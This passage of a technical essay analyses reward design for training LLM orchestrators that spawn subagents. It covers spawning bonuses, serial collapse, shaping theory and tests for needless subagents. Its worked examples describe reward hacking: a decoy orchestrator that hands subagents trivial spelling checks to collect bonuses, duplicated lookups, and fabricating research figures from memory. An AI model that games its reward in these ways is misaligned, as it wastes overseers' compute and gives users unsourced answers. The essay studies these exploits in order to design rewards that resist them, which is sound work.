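Item F1, which runs from 0 to 1, makes up most of the reward. The 0.05 is a small exception to rewarding only the final result. Only subagents have the browsing tools, so the orchestrator must start at least one to get the 0.05. It is in effect a tiny bonus for spawning subagents, though one is enough to get it.

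Xu and colleagues report behaviour before and after 150 training steps, without a curve for the steps between:

| Average per attempt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Subagents started | 7.2 | 14.1 |
| Orchestrator turns | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Turns per subagent | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| Turns by all agents | 23.2 | 91.0 |

The number of subagents almost doubled with hardly any reward for starting them. Xu and colleagues describe this as learning to work more broadly, but the averages suggest that the orchestrator mostly learned to delegate in more rounds. Not counting its last turn, which is the answer, it went from about 1.3 rounds to about 2.8. Each round had between five and six subagents before training and about five after.

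The trained system is also much slower by this measure. If every subagent took the average number of turns, the critical path would have grown from about 6 turns to about 21. The true figures are higher, because each round lasts as long as its longest-running subagent. The reward did not discourage this, because its length penalty applies to the response and not to the number of turns.

The extra work did improve the answers. On WideSearch, the benchmark that Moonshot also used, item F1 rose from 31.2 to 40.0 percent, while a single agent trained on the same data scored 28.1. When Xu and colleagues varied the number of parallel subagents, the trained model kept improving up to ten, whereas the untrained model got worse at ten, probably because its orchestrator couldn't reconcile conflicting reports. These results make it unlikely that most of the additional subagents were useless, but they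 don't show that all 14 were needed.

Xu and colleagues worried about the opposite of collapse, a common failure in which the orchestrator "repeatedly" starts subagents without improving the answer. An outcome reward gives no credit for this, but it can still reinforce it by accident in attempts that succeed. An attempt with 12 subagents would also contribute 13 agents' worth of text to training, compared with 4 from an attempt with 3 subagents.

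Xu and colleagues average over the agents in each attempt, so that a large team has no more influence on training than a small one. The averaging doesn't penalize needless subagents, though. If two attempts earn the same reward, both receive the same advantage, whether they used 3 subagents or 12. The paper reports no run without the averaging, so its effect on the number of subagents is unknown.

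### Three reasons for working alone

An orchestrator that rarely delegates may be making a good decision. Some tasks are sequential and leave nothing to hand off. Others can be divided, but the coordination problems outweigh the benefits because the briefs lose information or the reports are hard to merge. In the remaining cases delegation would help, but the orchestrator never explored it enough to become good at it. Only this last case is serial collapse, and it is the only one where a bonus is a sensible remedy.

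How much threads speed up reasoning depends on the task. In ThreadWeaver's tests, some MATH500 problems ran up to 3.05 times faster with threads, while others gained nothing or became slightly slower. Lian and colleagues point to Amdahl's law, which says that the serial part of a job limits the speedup from parallel work. If 80 percent of the reasoning has to happen in order, threads can make the whole at most 1.25 times faster. Parason's parallel use fell under a latency penalty, which may likewise have been partly appropriate because some problems gain little from threads.

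A model that is new to parallel work performs badly whether or not coordination itself hurts performance, so the effects of coordination are hard to tell apart from lack of practice. Lian and colleagues trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter base model on about 1,000 serial solutions and another on 959 parallel ones. On AIME24, the serial copy scored 55.1 percent and the parallel copy 45.5 percent. An outcome reward at that point would train the model to fork less, even if forking would eventually have improved its results.

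An experiment could separate the three by forcing the issue. Researchers would take one model and train two copies for accuracy on the same tasks, requiring one copy to delegate in every attempt and the other to work alone. They would compare the copies at the start and again after enough practice:

| Reason for working alone | Forced delegation at the start | Forced delegation after practice |
|---|---|---|
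| The task is sequential | No better and no faster | No better and no faster |
| Coordination costs too much | Worse | Still worse, though parts run in parallel |
| The model never explored | Worse | Better than working alone |

They would then drop the requirement and continue with the outcome reward alone. If the practised copy kept delegating while an untouched copy never started, the untouched copy had been in serial collapse. The researchers would have to record the critical path as well as accuracy, because delegation that improves only speed may fade under an outcome reward. Users would count that as a loss, even though the orchestrator had fully explored delegation.

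The tasks would also need a known structure. *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) partly meets this need with controlled tasks that vary in depth, breadth and the amount of work that can run in parallel. Its trained orchestrator started more subagents as the tasks became more complex, and its designs largely matched their structure, but it didn't necessarily outperform a single agent. An orchestrator can therefore divide a task correctly and still gain nothing from doing so, as expected when coordination overhead is too high.

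No published study combines all these steps, though several have tested some of them. Pan and colleagues fixed the number of child threads and found that the model had been starting too few, which the outcome reward then corrected. Zheng and colleagues rewarded branching, then stopped, and saw it decline while accuracy improved. It seems more likely that the model no longer needed branching than that it had never explored it. Gandhi and colleagues used no bonus in their main crafting runs, but their model already delegated sometimes before training.

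The best argument for a bonus is that ParaManager was less accurate without its diversity reward. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* attributes the loss to "path collapse", in which the model settles early on a few sequences of tools. But the paper measured the variety of tools, not the amount of delegation.

Under outcome rewards, delegation has therefore survived where the task was too large for one context window or the orchestrator had no other way to work, and it has declined on mathematics problems that a single chain of reasoning could handle. Before reinforcement learning began, all these models had worked examples or a suitable prompt, or already tended to delegate. None of the runs shows how an outcome reward affects an orchestrator that almost never spawns subagents, on tasks where learning to do so would increase its reward.

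## Which exploits each reward leaves open

All four episodes of the 24-company task end in the same correct answer, so an outcome reward scores them equally. In episode A, the orchestrator works alone. In B, three subagents share the 24 lookups, and C adds nine subagents that repeat the same lookups. In D, the decoy, the orchestrator gives 12 subagents trivial tasks such as spelling checks and then does the lookups itself.

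The table shows how each episode scores on the quantities that developers reward or limit. ThreadWeaver's bonus normally counts tokens, but here it counts steps. The last row is the critical path plus a small penalty for total work.

| Quantity | A, serial | B, balanced | C, duplicated | D, decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subagents started | 0 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Share of subtasks finished | none | 100% | 100% | 100% |
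| Critical path (lower is better) | 25 | 10 | 10 | 27 |
| Total work (lower is better) | 25 | 26 | 98 | 38 |
| Acceleration ratio, 1 − path ÷ work | 0 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| ThreadWeaver's capped bonus | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Path + 0.05 × work (lower is better) | 26.3 | 11.3 | 14.9 | 28.9 |

A developer should prefer episode B, because no other episode is faster and only A does less work, by one step. B ranks first without a tie only in the last row.

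### Counts and rates

A bonus for each subagent puts C and D far ahead of B. Gandhi and colleagues tested a count bonus that adds 0.4 for each successful subagent. With the point for a correct answer, episodes A to D earn 1.0, 2.2, 5.8 and 5.8. If the four form one group, the average is 3.7, so A and B both score below it, and training would make the useful division of work rarer along with the serial attempt.

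A bonus for the success rate gives B, C and D the same reward of 1.4, while A earns 1.0. This removes the advantage of starting extra subagents, but the reward still doesn't favor B over D, because a subagent that checks a spelling succeeds just as surely as one that finds eight founding years.

The tie ends and the decoy scores higher as soon as the useful work becomes difficult. If one of B's three subagents fails and the orchestrator does the missing work itself, B's success rate drops to 67 percent and its bonus to 0.27, while D still receives the full 0.4.

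The *Kimi K2.5* reward combines the two kinds of bonus by adding a finish rate to its instantiation term, but this does not help here. B, C and D all have a finish rate of 100 percent, so only the instantiation term can separate them. C and D score higher than B if that term grows with the number of subagents, and all three tie if it is a fixed amount for any delegation.

Lyu and colleagues' leaf-coverage reward separates B from C and D. Each hand-off in B covers a third of the tree and earns 0.33, while each hand-off in C or D earns 0.08. But an orchestrator that gave all 24 lookups to a single subagent would earn 1.0 for that hand-off, even though its critical path would be 26 steps, one more than if it worked alone.

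### Paths, ratios and caps

A hypothetical limit of 20 critical steps rules out D as well as A, but it gives the orchestrator no reason to prefer B to C, because both finish in 10.

D fails because the orchestrator does all 24 lookups itself, one after another, which would exceed the limit even without the errands. If the orchestrator instead started nine spelling checks in the same batch as B's three useful subagents, the critical path would still be 10 steps, and total work would rise from 26 to 35. A limit or penalty on the critical path therefore discourages needless subagents only when they delay the answer.

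The acceleration ratio is worse because it rises with duplicated work. It ranks C first at 0.90, ahead of B at 0.62. It also ranks D above A, although D takes longer and does more work.

ThreadWeaver's cap of 0.2 stops C from earning more than B, because half of B's ratio, 0.31, already exceeds it. The decoy, D, still gains. In a group of all four episodes, subtracting the average reward leaves advantages of −0.14 for A, +0.06 for B and C, and +0.01 for D, so training would make D slightly more likely even though it is the slowest episode. With 19 errands instead of 12, D would reach the cap and tie with B.

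The cap protects against duplicates only on tasks that divide well. If the orchestrator has to spend 30 more sequential steps analysing the 24 dates, B's path is 40 steps and its total work is 56, which gives a bonus of 0.14. C has the same path but a total of 128, so it earns the full 0.20. Duplication raises the bonus again because the honest division no longer reaches the cap.

### Charging for work as well as time

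C is easy to detect from its total work. However, a penalty on total work alone ranks A above B by one step. In a group of correct attempts that all resemble either A or B, standard GRPO would scale that gap up as if it were a large one. The orchestrator would learn to work alone to save a single step, so the reward itself would cause serial collapse.

ParaManager's reward avoids this with an allowance. The cost score falls only when an attempt's calls exceed 8 units, so B's three subagents don't reduce it, while the 12 subagents in C and D halve it. Setting aside the system's other reward terms and its limits on rounds and calls, the breadth bonus and the cost score together give A 0.5, B 1.0, and C and D 0.75 each. This ranking is right, but it depends on a fixed allowance. B could add five spelling checks without reducing its cost score, and an attempt at a task that needs 20 subagents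 would lose the whole cost score.

Adding the critical path to 0.05 times the total work also ranks B first, without a bonus for spawning. B stays first at any weight above 0 and below 15, but the order of A and C depends more on the weight. At 0.05, 20 steps of work count the same as one step of waiting. C finishes 15 steps sooner than A but does 73 more steps of work, so it ranks above A at weights below about 0.2 and below A at higher weights. A user waiting for an answer and a company paying for the computers might reasonably disagree about which is better.

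The weight also determines how finely the orchestrator should divide the task. Going by the step counts in the table, 24 subagents with one lookup each would be best, because starting a subagent adds no steps. In practice, each subagent has to read its brief and write a report. If that takes two steps per subagent, the best number is 12 at a weight of 0.05 and four to six at a weight of 0.5. Twelve subagents are wasteful in episode C because they repeat one another's work, but 12 could be the right number if the lookups were separate and computing were cheap.

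Wu and colleagues leave such terms out of their reward partly because someone has to set the weights by hand. Penalizing steps also lets an orchestrator exploit the reward by doing too little. If it guesses all 24 years, its path and its total are each one step, so it scores better than B. Rewarding only correct answers prevents most of this. If a correct answer earns 1 minus a hundredth of the combined penalty and a wrong answer earns nothing, the four episodes earn 0.74, 0.89, 0.85 and 0.71.

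Even then, the orchestrator may get more reward by skipping some of the research. If it looks up 12 companies with three subagents and fills in the other 12 from memory, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.93. It therefore gains from this shortcut whenever it expects to be right more than about 95 percent of the time. Some developers would call that good judgement, but it would be a hack in a research system whose users expect a source for every figure.

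### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards to guide a learner, called reward shaping, is much older than language models, and an early failure resembles the problem with spawning. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

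In Klassen's simplified version, each step loses the cyclist 1 point, each step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. Riding one step forward and one step back earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so a cyclist that repeats this for long enough collects more points than one that goes straight to the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that does not have this problem. It starts with a potential Φ, a number assigned to every state the learner can be in. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

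F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. If later rewards count in full, γ is 1, and the bonuses in one episode add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_end) − Φ(s_last)] = Φ(s_end) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate term cancels. In Klassen's example, the cyclist loses 3 points for each step back, so a loop forward and back loses 2 points overall, the same as without the bonus.

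Every attempt at a task starts in the same state, so if every final state has zero potential, shaping adds the same total, −Φ(s₀), to each attempt, whatever the learner does in between. Adding a constant can't change which policy, or way of acting, is best. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, credits the condition on final states to later work by Grześ rather than to the original theorem.

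Until the episode ends, a spawning bonus of 0.1 per subagent gives the same reward as shaping with a potential Φ equal to 0.1 times the number of subagents started so far. Each new subagent raises Φ by 0.1 and earns a bonus of 0.1. But Φ must return to zero at the end of the episode, so with shaping the orchestrator in B loses 0.3 and the one in C loses 1.2, which leaves each with a net bonus of zero.

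An ordinary spawning bonus does not include this repayment. C keeps its 1.2 and B keeps its 0.3, so the bonus depends on what the orchestrator did and can change which behaviour is best. The finish rate and the acceleration bonus have the same problem, because each leaves some attempts with more extra reward than others.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other change to the reward except rescaling can make a worse policy look best in some task. Whether a spawning bonus does harm depends on the task. In the 24-company task, an orchestrator that maximises the bonus still answers correctly and merely wastes work. In the crafting puzzles, the count bonus could give a wrong attempt more reward than a correct one.

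Giving the bonus only once helps but doesn't restore the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards that a language model wrote for other learners, notes that a one-time milestone bonus doesn't accumulate but can still change which attempts score best. For example, a fixed bonus for any delegation at all still puts D above A.

Switching to a potential-based spawning bonus wouldn't help trainers who use GRPO. GRPO gives each attempt one score, and the bonus would add the same constant to every score, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes a related problem in tasks whose only reward comes at a goal. If final potentials are zero, all attempts that miss the goal earn the same total, so the shaping gives the learner no lasting push to explore. An orchestrator in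 serial collapse would get no encouragement from the bonus to try a subagent.

Potentials can help learners that estimate the value of each state as they go. Bahrpeyma cites a result that, for simple learners of this kind, adding a fixed potential affects learning in the same way as starting with different value estimates. GRPO keeps no such estimates, so a bonus can teach spawning through whole-attempt scores only if it gives some attempts more reward than others. That difference in reward also means the theorem no longer protects against exploits.

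### Does the habit outlast the bonus?

Annealing is the usual answer to this problem. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) studies a bonus that shrinks steadily to zero and proves that once the decay ends, any fixed policy earns exactly what it would have earned without the bonus. This proof covers the reward, but the learner still starts the last phase with habits from earlier training, because the decay, in the paper's words, removes the disturbance "without erasing the earlier training path".

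*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) reports a more hopeful result for a bonus that is based on an adviser's suggestions and gradually reduced to zero. In its experiments, the learner found the best policy even when the adviser was bad. But that learner occasionally chose actions at random, so it kept trying alternatives to its habits, whereas an orchestrator trained with GRPO learns only from the attempts it samples.

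A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose an orchestrator chooses between duplicating work, as in C, and dividing it cleanly, as in B. It duplicates in a share p of its attempts. If q_C and q_B are the success rates of the two habits, the average push that plain outcome training gives to duplication is proportional to

p · (1 − p) · (q_C − q_B)

If both habits succeed equally often, the last factor is zero, so the average push is also zero. Training no longer favours duplication, but it doesn't remove it either. In any single update, duplication may become a little more or less common by chance, depending on which attempts succeed.

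Training can take a long time to remove even a harmful habit. If duplication lowers success from 80 to 78 percent, the trainer needs roughly 800 attempts of each kind before the difference is as large as its standard error. The factor p · (1 − p) slows training further when the habit is very common. At p = 0.995, it is about 50 times smaller than at p = 0.5, and only about 4 percent of groups of eight contain an attempt without duplication. This is the reverse of serial collapse, because the orchestrator almost always spawns too many subagents and rarely produces the leaner attempts it could learn from.

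After annealing, training therefore discourages a habit only if it lowers the outcome reward. Under a critical-step limit of 20, D fails, so training discourages it as long as some attempts in the group succeed. C stays within the limit and answers correctly, so the final reward doesn't penalize it, and training doesn't push an orchestrator that already starts duplicates to stop.

Duplicates can lower outcome reward in some tasks. Twelve reports take up more of the orchestrator's context than three and may contradict one another, and subagents that share resources may use up what others need. Duplicates can also raise accuracy when a second opinion catches an error, and an outcome reward then correctly favors them. The habits most likely to survive annealing are those that use extra computing power without affecting the answer.

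### Evidence from trained systems

Nobody has published a count of needless subagents before and after a spawning bonus ends. Parallel blocks became less frequent once Zheng and colleagues stopped rewarding them, but their measure did not separate useful branches from useless ones.

*SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for orchestrators, tested Kimi K2.5 after its bonuses had ended. On average, K2.5 ran more subagents at once than any other model tested, but its time saving was no larger than that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. *SwarmBench* measures the saving as the time the same work would take in sequence divided by the actual time, so duplicated work can inflate it.

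This pattern is weak evidence that a habit of starting too many subagents survived. Qwen3.5-397B, a model from another developer, also ran far more subagents at once than most of the models, and the benchmark's developers suggest that both it and K2.5 respond readily to prompts that call for parallel work. Without a comparison to the same model trained without the bonus, nobody can tell how much of K2.5's behaviour the bonus caused.

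Wu and colleagues report more encouraging results from training without a bonus. Their team reward depends only on the final answer, but a judge decides whether each subagent should share in the credit or blame for it. On BrowseComp, this raised accuracy by 2.49 points and cut the critical path by 24.5 percent, compared with a version in which every subagent received the team's credit. They hypothesize that the orchestrator has less need for extra searches when subagents' reports are more reliable. If they are right, better subagents could remove some of the duplicated work that occurs even without a bonus.

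### Choosing a schedule

Zhang found no principled schedule for reducing orchestration bonuses in the works surveyed up to 4 May 2026. The survey compares how these bonuses become harmful late in training to "the potential-based shaping pathology". The label is misleading because potential-based bonuses avoid this problem, but the bonuses developers use do have it.

Zhang also suggests adapting methods that automatically balance several training signals in other areas of machine learning. These could keep a spawning bonus and the outcome reward from overwhelming each other, but they wouldn't determine when the bonus is no longer needed.

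Bahrpeyma's August 2026 review of adaptive rewards across reinforcement learning distinguishes fixed schedules, which follow the amount of training, from methods that adjust a bonus according to measured performance. The second kind is closer to what Zhang wants, but Bahrpeyma says the relationship between how fast a reward changes and how stable the learner remains is unresolved.

The theorem about potentials that change during training doesn't cover annealing an ordinary spawning bonus. It requires the bonus at each step to be the new potential after the step minus the old potential before it, so that the terms still cancel, and a shrinking spawning bonus doesn't meet that condition. The theorem also doesn't settle which habits a learner acquires during training, and those habits are the difficulty here.

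The 2020 paper on advice used a fast decay for bad advice and a slow one for good advice, which was possible because the experimenters knew which advice was which. In a single training run, a spawning bonus can be good advice for a broad web search and bad advice for a chain of dependent questions. If its weight decays at one speed, the bonus fades too soon for the search or lasts too long for the chain.

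Keeping a small penalty on total work after the bonus is gone would reduce dependence on the schedule. If a correct answer earns 1 minus 0.001 for each step of total work, and the limit of 20 critical steps stays in place, A and D fail, B earns 0.974 and C earns 0.902. Duplication then lowers the reward throughout training, and the limit keeps the penalty from pushing the orchestrator back to working alone.

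The published Kimi K2.5 reward has the step limit but no such penalty. Combining the two also requires a limit that suits each task. A limit of 20 steps is sensible for 24 independent lookups, but it would make a task with 24 dependent steps impossible.

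## Telling needless subagents from useful ones

An orchestrator that starts 100 subagents may be exploiting a bonus, or it may have a task with 100 independent parts, so the number alone doesn't show whether the subagents are needless. This suggests a counterfactual definition, in which a subagent is needless if removing its result would make neither the outcome nor the running time worse.

In the balanced episode of the 24-company task, all three subagents are useful. If one were removed, the orchestrator would have to either leave out eight companies or look them up itself, which would lengthen the critical path from 10 steps to 18. In the decoy episode, the orchestrator would lose nothing without the 12 spelling checks.

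Needless subagents are harder to identify in the duplicated episode. Suppose its 12 subagents form three groups of four, and everyone in a group looks up the same eight companies. Removing any one subagent does no harm, because three others return the same results, but removing all 12 would. A fair test removes subagents one at a time and stops when the next removal would do harm, which here leaves three, one from each group. Which three remain depends on the order of removal, so the test can count the needless subagents but can't identify them.

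The definition doesn't account for how much computation a subagent uses. A subagent that shortens the critical path by one step but adds 50 steps of work counts as useful, so the developer has to decide separately whether the time saved is worth the extra computation.

### Replaying an episode without one subagent

The most direct test is to restore an episode to the moment when the reports come back, delete one subagent's brief and report, and let the orchestrator continue. The developer then compares the result with replays that keep every report.

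Ordinary logs can't replace this test. Zhang writes the value of spawning at a given moment as

E[R | G, spawn] − E[R | G, no spawn]

Here E is the average, R is the reward and G is everything that happened up to that moment. Each attempt contains only one of the two branches, and comparing attempts that spawned subagents with attempts that didn't mixes different histories. For example, if an orchestrator mostly spawns subagents when it is already stuck, they will look harmful even if they help. Replaying the attempt from the same history with the other choice supplies the missing branch.

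Testing takes many replays mainly because the same history can lead to a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Suppose the orchestrator succeeds 80 percent of the time with all its reports. By the usual statistical standards, a developer needs about 80 replays of each kind to detect a drop to 60 percent, and about 1,100 to detect a drop to 75 percent. Testing all 12 subagents of one episode for the smaller effect would take more than 14,000 replays. A developer can use fewer replays by testing a sample of subagents from many episodes and estimating what share of them is needless.

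Deleting a report also doesn't undo what the subagent did. In the crafting puzzles, the ingredients it used would still be gone, and in a software project, its edits would still be in the files. The developer then has to restore the environment and rerun everything that came after the subagent's launch.

Backup subagents should also be judged by their average value. Suppose each of three subagents completes its part 90 percent of the time. All three succeed in only 73 percent of episodes, but with an independent backup for each part, the figure rises to 97 percent. In most episodes the backups change nothing, so they will look needless in a replay that starts after the reports have arrived. Their value can be measured with a replay that starts before the launch, because the remaining subagents can then fail as often as they normally would. This takes much more compute, since the subagents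 have to do their work again. Parason's failed trial branches should likewise be judged by their average value, not by whether the final answer used them.

### Cheaper tests

A serial replay gives one agent the whole team's budget and no subagents. The duplicated episode used 98 steps. Given that budget, a single agent would answer correctly after 25 steps, 15 steps later than the team. The team passes the test even though nine of its subagents are needless, so the test evaluates the decision to delegate, not the number of subagents. It also favours the team if the model has had little practice working alone.

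Two other tests need only the log. One measures overlap, the share of searches or file reads that repeat another subagent's. In the duplicated episode, 96 lookups cover 24 companies, so 75 percent are repeats. Comparing actions is better than comparing reports, because two good subagents that take different routes to the same fact will write similar reports. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) mixes the two measures, defining redundancy as the average similarity of the agents' outputs but later describing it as the share of subtasks that several agents performed.

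The other test compares the work in each subtask with the work of writing its brief and reading its report. Kim and colleagues give an example from a planning benchmark based on the game Minecraft. A single agent crafted a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stones and crafting. In a team with an orchestrator, only the third agent's work was necessary, because the orchestrator had the first look up the recipe, which takes a moment, and the second check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

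| Test | Extra runs | Duplicated episode | Decoy episode | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop subagents one by one | Many | 9 of 12 needless | 12 of 12 needless | Chance; misses insurance |
| Serial replay, same budget | Some | Team faster, 10 steps to 25 | Team slower, 27 steps to 25 | Judges only the whole team |
| Overlap of actions | None | 75% of lookups repeat | No repeats | Penalises useful cross-checks |
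| Work per subtask | None | 8 steps each | 1 step each | A short subtask can be vital |

A subagent that does long, original and irrelevant work passes both log tests. Only the replays can expose it.

### What the log must contain

Zhang's survey includes a machine-readable schema for episode logs. It requires identifiers for the episode and the task, a list of events, the links between them, the rewards and the costs. Events include an orchestrator's decision, the start of a subagent, a message, a tool call and its result, a subagent's return and the merging of reports. Each link records that one event came before, caused or fed into another.

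A log with timed events and these links is enough to calculate the critical path, the work in each subtask, and the critical path without a given branch. It also shows which reports reached the merge, but not whether they influenced the answer, since an orchestrator can read a report without using it.

The schema stores prompts and tool results as references, so a company can publish the structure of an episode and keep the text private. Outsiders then can't measure overlap unless the company also publishes something like a fingerprint of each query, which would let them count repeated queries without reading the text.

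Besides the required fields, the developer has to save what a replay needs, which is the model version, its sampling settings, the orchestrator's context at each launch and a copy of the environment, including the web pages that the subagents read. The log should also include decisions not to spawn, because every comparison is between spawning and not spawning. It should list each reward term separately, so that an auditor can see whether the model was rewarded for needless subagents.

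### When repeated work pays

*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) describes a case where repeated work was valuable. In each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Moghe and Chin used an open model, DeepSeek V3.2, without training it further.

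In their simpler system, five instances called explorers study the same examples and write notes on possible patterns. Five others, called definers, each read all the notes and write a program for the rule. The system runs the programs on the examples and submits up to two different answers. It solved 57.50 percent of 400 puzzles at $0.25 each. It solved at most 52.75 percent with two explorers and at most 45.5 percent with one. An overlap test would probably have flagged most of the explorers, since all five had the same assignment.

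A second system lets each definer start two more explorers when its program fails, up to three times. The definer gives them a note that mostly lists ideas it has ruled out. This version solved 67.25 percent of the puzzles at $0.62 per puzzle.

One puzzle shows why the extra explorers can help. The solver must draw a border around a nested shape, and two rules for its thickness fit all five examples. One rule uses the colours' numbers and the gaps between the shapes, and the other uses the size of the innermost shape. On the test grid, the colour rule gives a thickness of 5 and the size rule gives 4, which is correct. All five definers in the simpler system chose the colour rule, as did four of the five in the second system. Adding more copies of those definers would probably not have helped, because they all made the same mistake. The fifth definer in the second system started two explorers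 and asked them whether the inner shape mattered, and they found the size rule.

The way the system merged answers was just as important. It treats definers with identical predictions as one candidate, so the four wrong definers used only one of the two permitted answers. A majority vote would have discarded the correct answer. A limit of one answer would have discarded it too, because the system breaks ties by the definers' order.

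The evidence that spawning caused the overall gain is weaker. Moghe and Chin count 45 puzzles that the second system solved and the first didn't, and in 31 of them the winning definer started extra explorers. But spawning was also common in failures. About a quarter of all definer runs used up their 15 iterations without producing a program that fitted even one example, and these runs launched explorers 2.2 times on average. The second system also allowed many more attempts at each program, which could explain part of the gain. Moghe and Chin didn't run it with spawning switched off. They call this the cleanest test but skipped it because of its cost.

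### When more agents add little

Google Research ran something close to the serial test on a large scale, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team, using the same prompts and tools and a matched computing budget. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, described 180 configurations, each combining a model, a way of organising agents and a benchmark. The paper by Kim and colleagues now covers 260, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

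On average, the teams scored 0.3 percent lower than the single agent, but the results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a team with an orchestrator raised the score from 0.349 to 0.631, a gain of 81 percent, because agents could study filings, news and operations separately. On the Minecraft planning tasks, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than the single agent.

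Repetition without any checking did badly. When several agents worked independently and the system simply joined their outputs, they solved 37.0 percent of tasks on average, compared with 46.6 percent for a single agent. In the grid puzzles, by contrast, the system could run every program on known examples and discard the failures, so an extra attempt could add a right answer with little risk of spoiling one.

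Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45 percent of the tasks. This threshold is the ratio of two estimated effects. One is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the other becomes uncertain once the analysis accounts for the results coming from only six benchmarks. Still, the rule predicted 94 percent of the cases on two benchmarks that they examined separately, so it may be a useful rough guide.

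The budgets were also less closely matched than they sound. Kim and colleagues report that the single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token as the team with an orchestrator, although both solved about 46 percent of tasks, so the team must have used far more tokens. The teams had no advantage on average despite this more generous treatment, which strengthens the finding. However, the study measured success and not speed, so it can't show that the extra agents were needless in the full sense of the definition.

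Later evidence on larger teams is mostly about speed. In a 2026 review, the writer Ramez Naam concludes that additional agents solve many problems faster, but that their gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. He describes these gains as logarithmic or weaker, so each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount or less. He also warns that there are fewer experiments than he would like.

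The newsletter Understanding AI reports similar findings from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's testing. The largest gain came from increasing the number of agents from one to 10. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. Most of the 100 agents were therefore useful with a two-hour deadline but nearly needless without one.

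Economists measure the efficiency of human teams with an exponent λ, where n workers together achieve as much as n^λ working separately. Toby Ord of Oxford University, whom the same article cites, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so 10 agents would do the work of three to five. However, researchers at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley found in September 2026 that teams beat individual agents on some benchmarks even when the individuals had plenty of time and resources, and that a single agent could not do one of the tasks at all.

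### Judging deployed models

Outsiders can usually see how many agents a product starts and how well it performs, but not the logs that the tests require. Kimi K2.5's results on *SwarmBench* look like over-delegation, but the benchmark's developers didn't remove any subagents to check.

Sometimes even the developer hasn't tested whether fewer agents would do as well. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in a few days. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on multi-agent systems, said he had no evidence that the task needed so many and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI hadn't tested this because running thousands of agents is expensive. Brown attributed the result mainly to the strength of the model and gave the multi-agent approach less than 10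 percent of the credit. Even if 1,000 agents would have been enough, the other 9,000 may have saved time.

A needless subagent is a reward hack if the model gets a bonus for each successful subagent, but not under an outcome reward, where it earns nothing even if it becomes more common by accident. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, so an outsider who doesn't know the reward can't tell whether it is reward hacking, even with clear proof that the subagents were needless.

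Several other causes can produce the same behaviour:

- **Prompts and tool descriptions.** K2.5's tool description, for example, encouraged parallel launches. Zhang points out that the harness, the software around a model, determines both what the model reads and which actions it can take. The same model in another harness is in effect a different agent.
- **A fixed team structure.** In the Minecraft example, the researchers had prescribed a team with an orchestrator, so the task went to several agents whether or not it divided well.
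- **Supervised examples.** Parallel-R1 branched on almost every problem before any reinforcement learning, because all its examples did.
- **Narrow training tasks.** A model that has practised only on tasks that divide well may go on dividing tasks that don't, even if every reward it received was deserved.

Outsiders can test some of these causes. If they rewrite the tool description and the number of subagents falls sharply, the description was contributing. The reward may still be a cause, because training may have made the model respond more strongly to such descriptions. The developer can also compare the model in the same harness before and after reinforcement learning. The best test is to retrain with one reward term changed, as Gandhi and colleagues did when they compared rewarding the number of successful subagents with rewarding the success rate.

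OpenAI has described its multi-agent training only in general terms. Brown said in interviews that the company now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools to message one another and encourages them to reach objectives together. He called this very difficult because earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. Those models tended to work by themselves, which resembles serial collapse, but Brown attributes this to their solo training rather than to a lack of practice at delegating.

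The article that reports his remarks doesn't specify the reward terms. "Encourages" could refer to a shared outcome reward, a bonus for cooperating or an instruction in the prompt, and each would imply a different reason for excess agents. Zhang found that the public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code likewise describes how these products run agents in parallel, but not whether reinforcement learning rewards the coordination.
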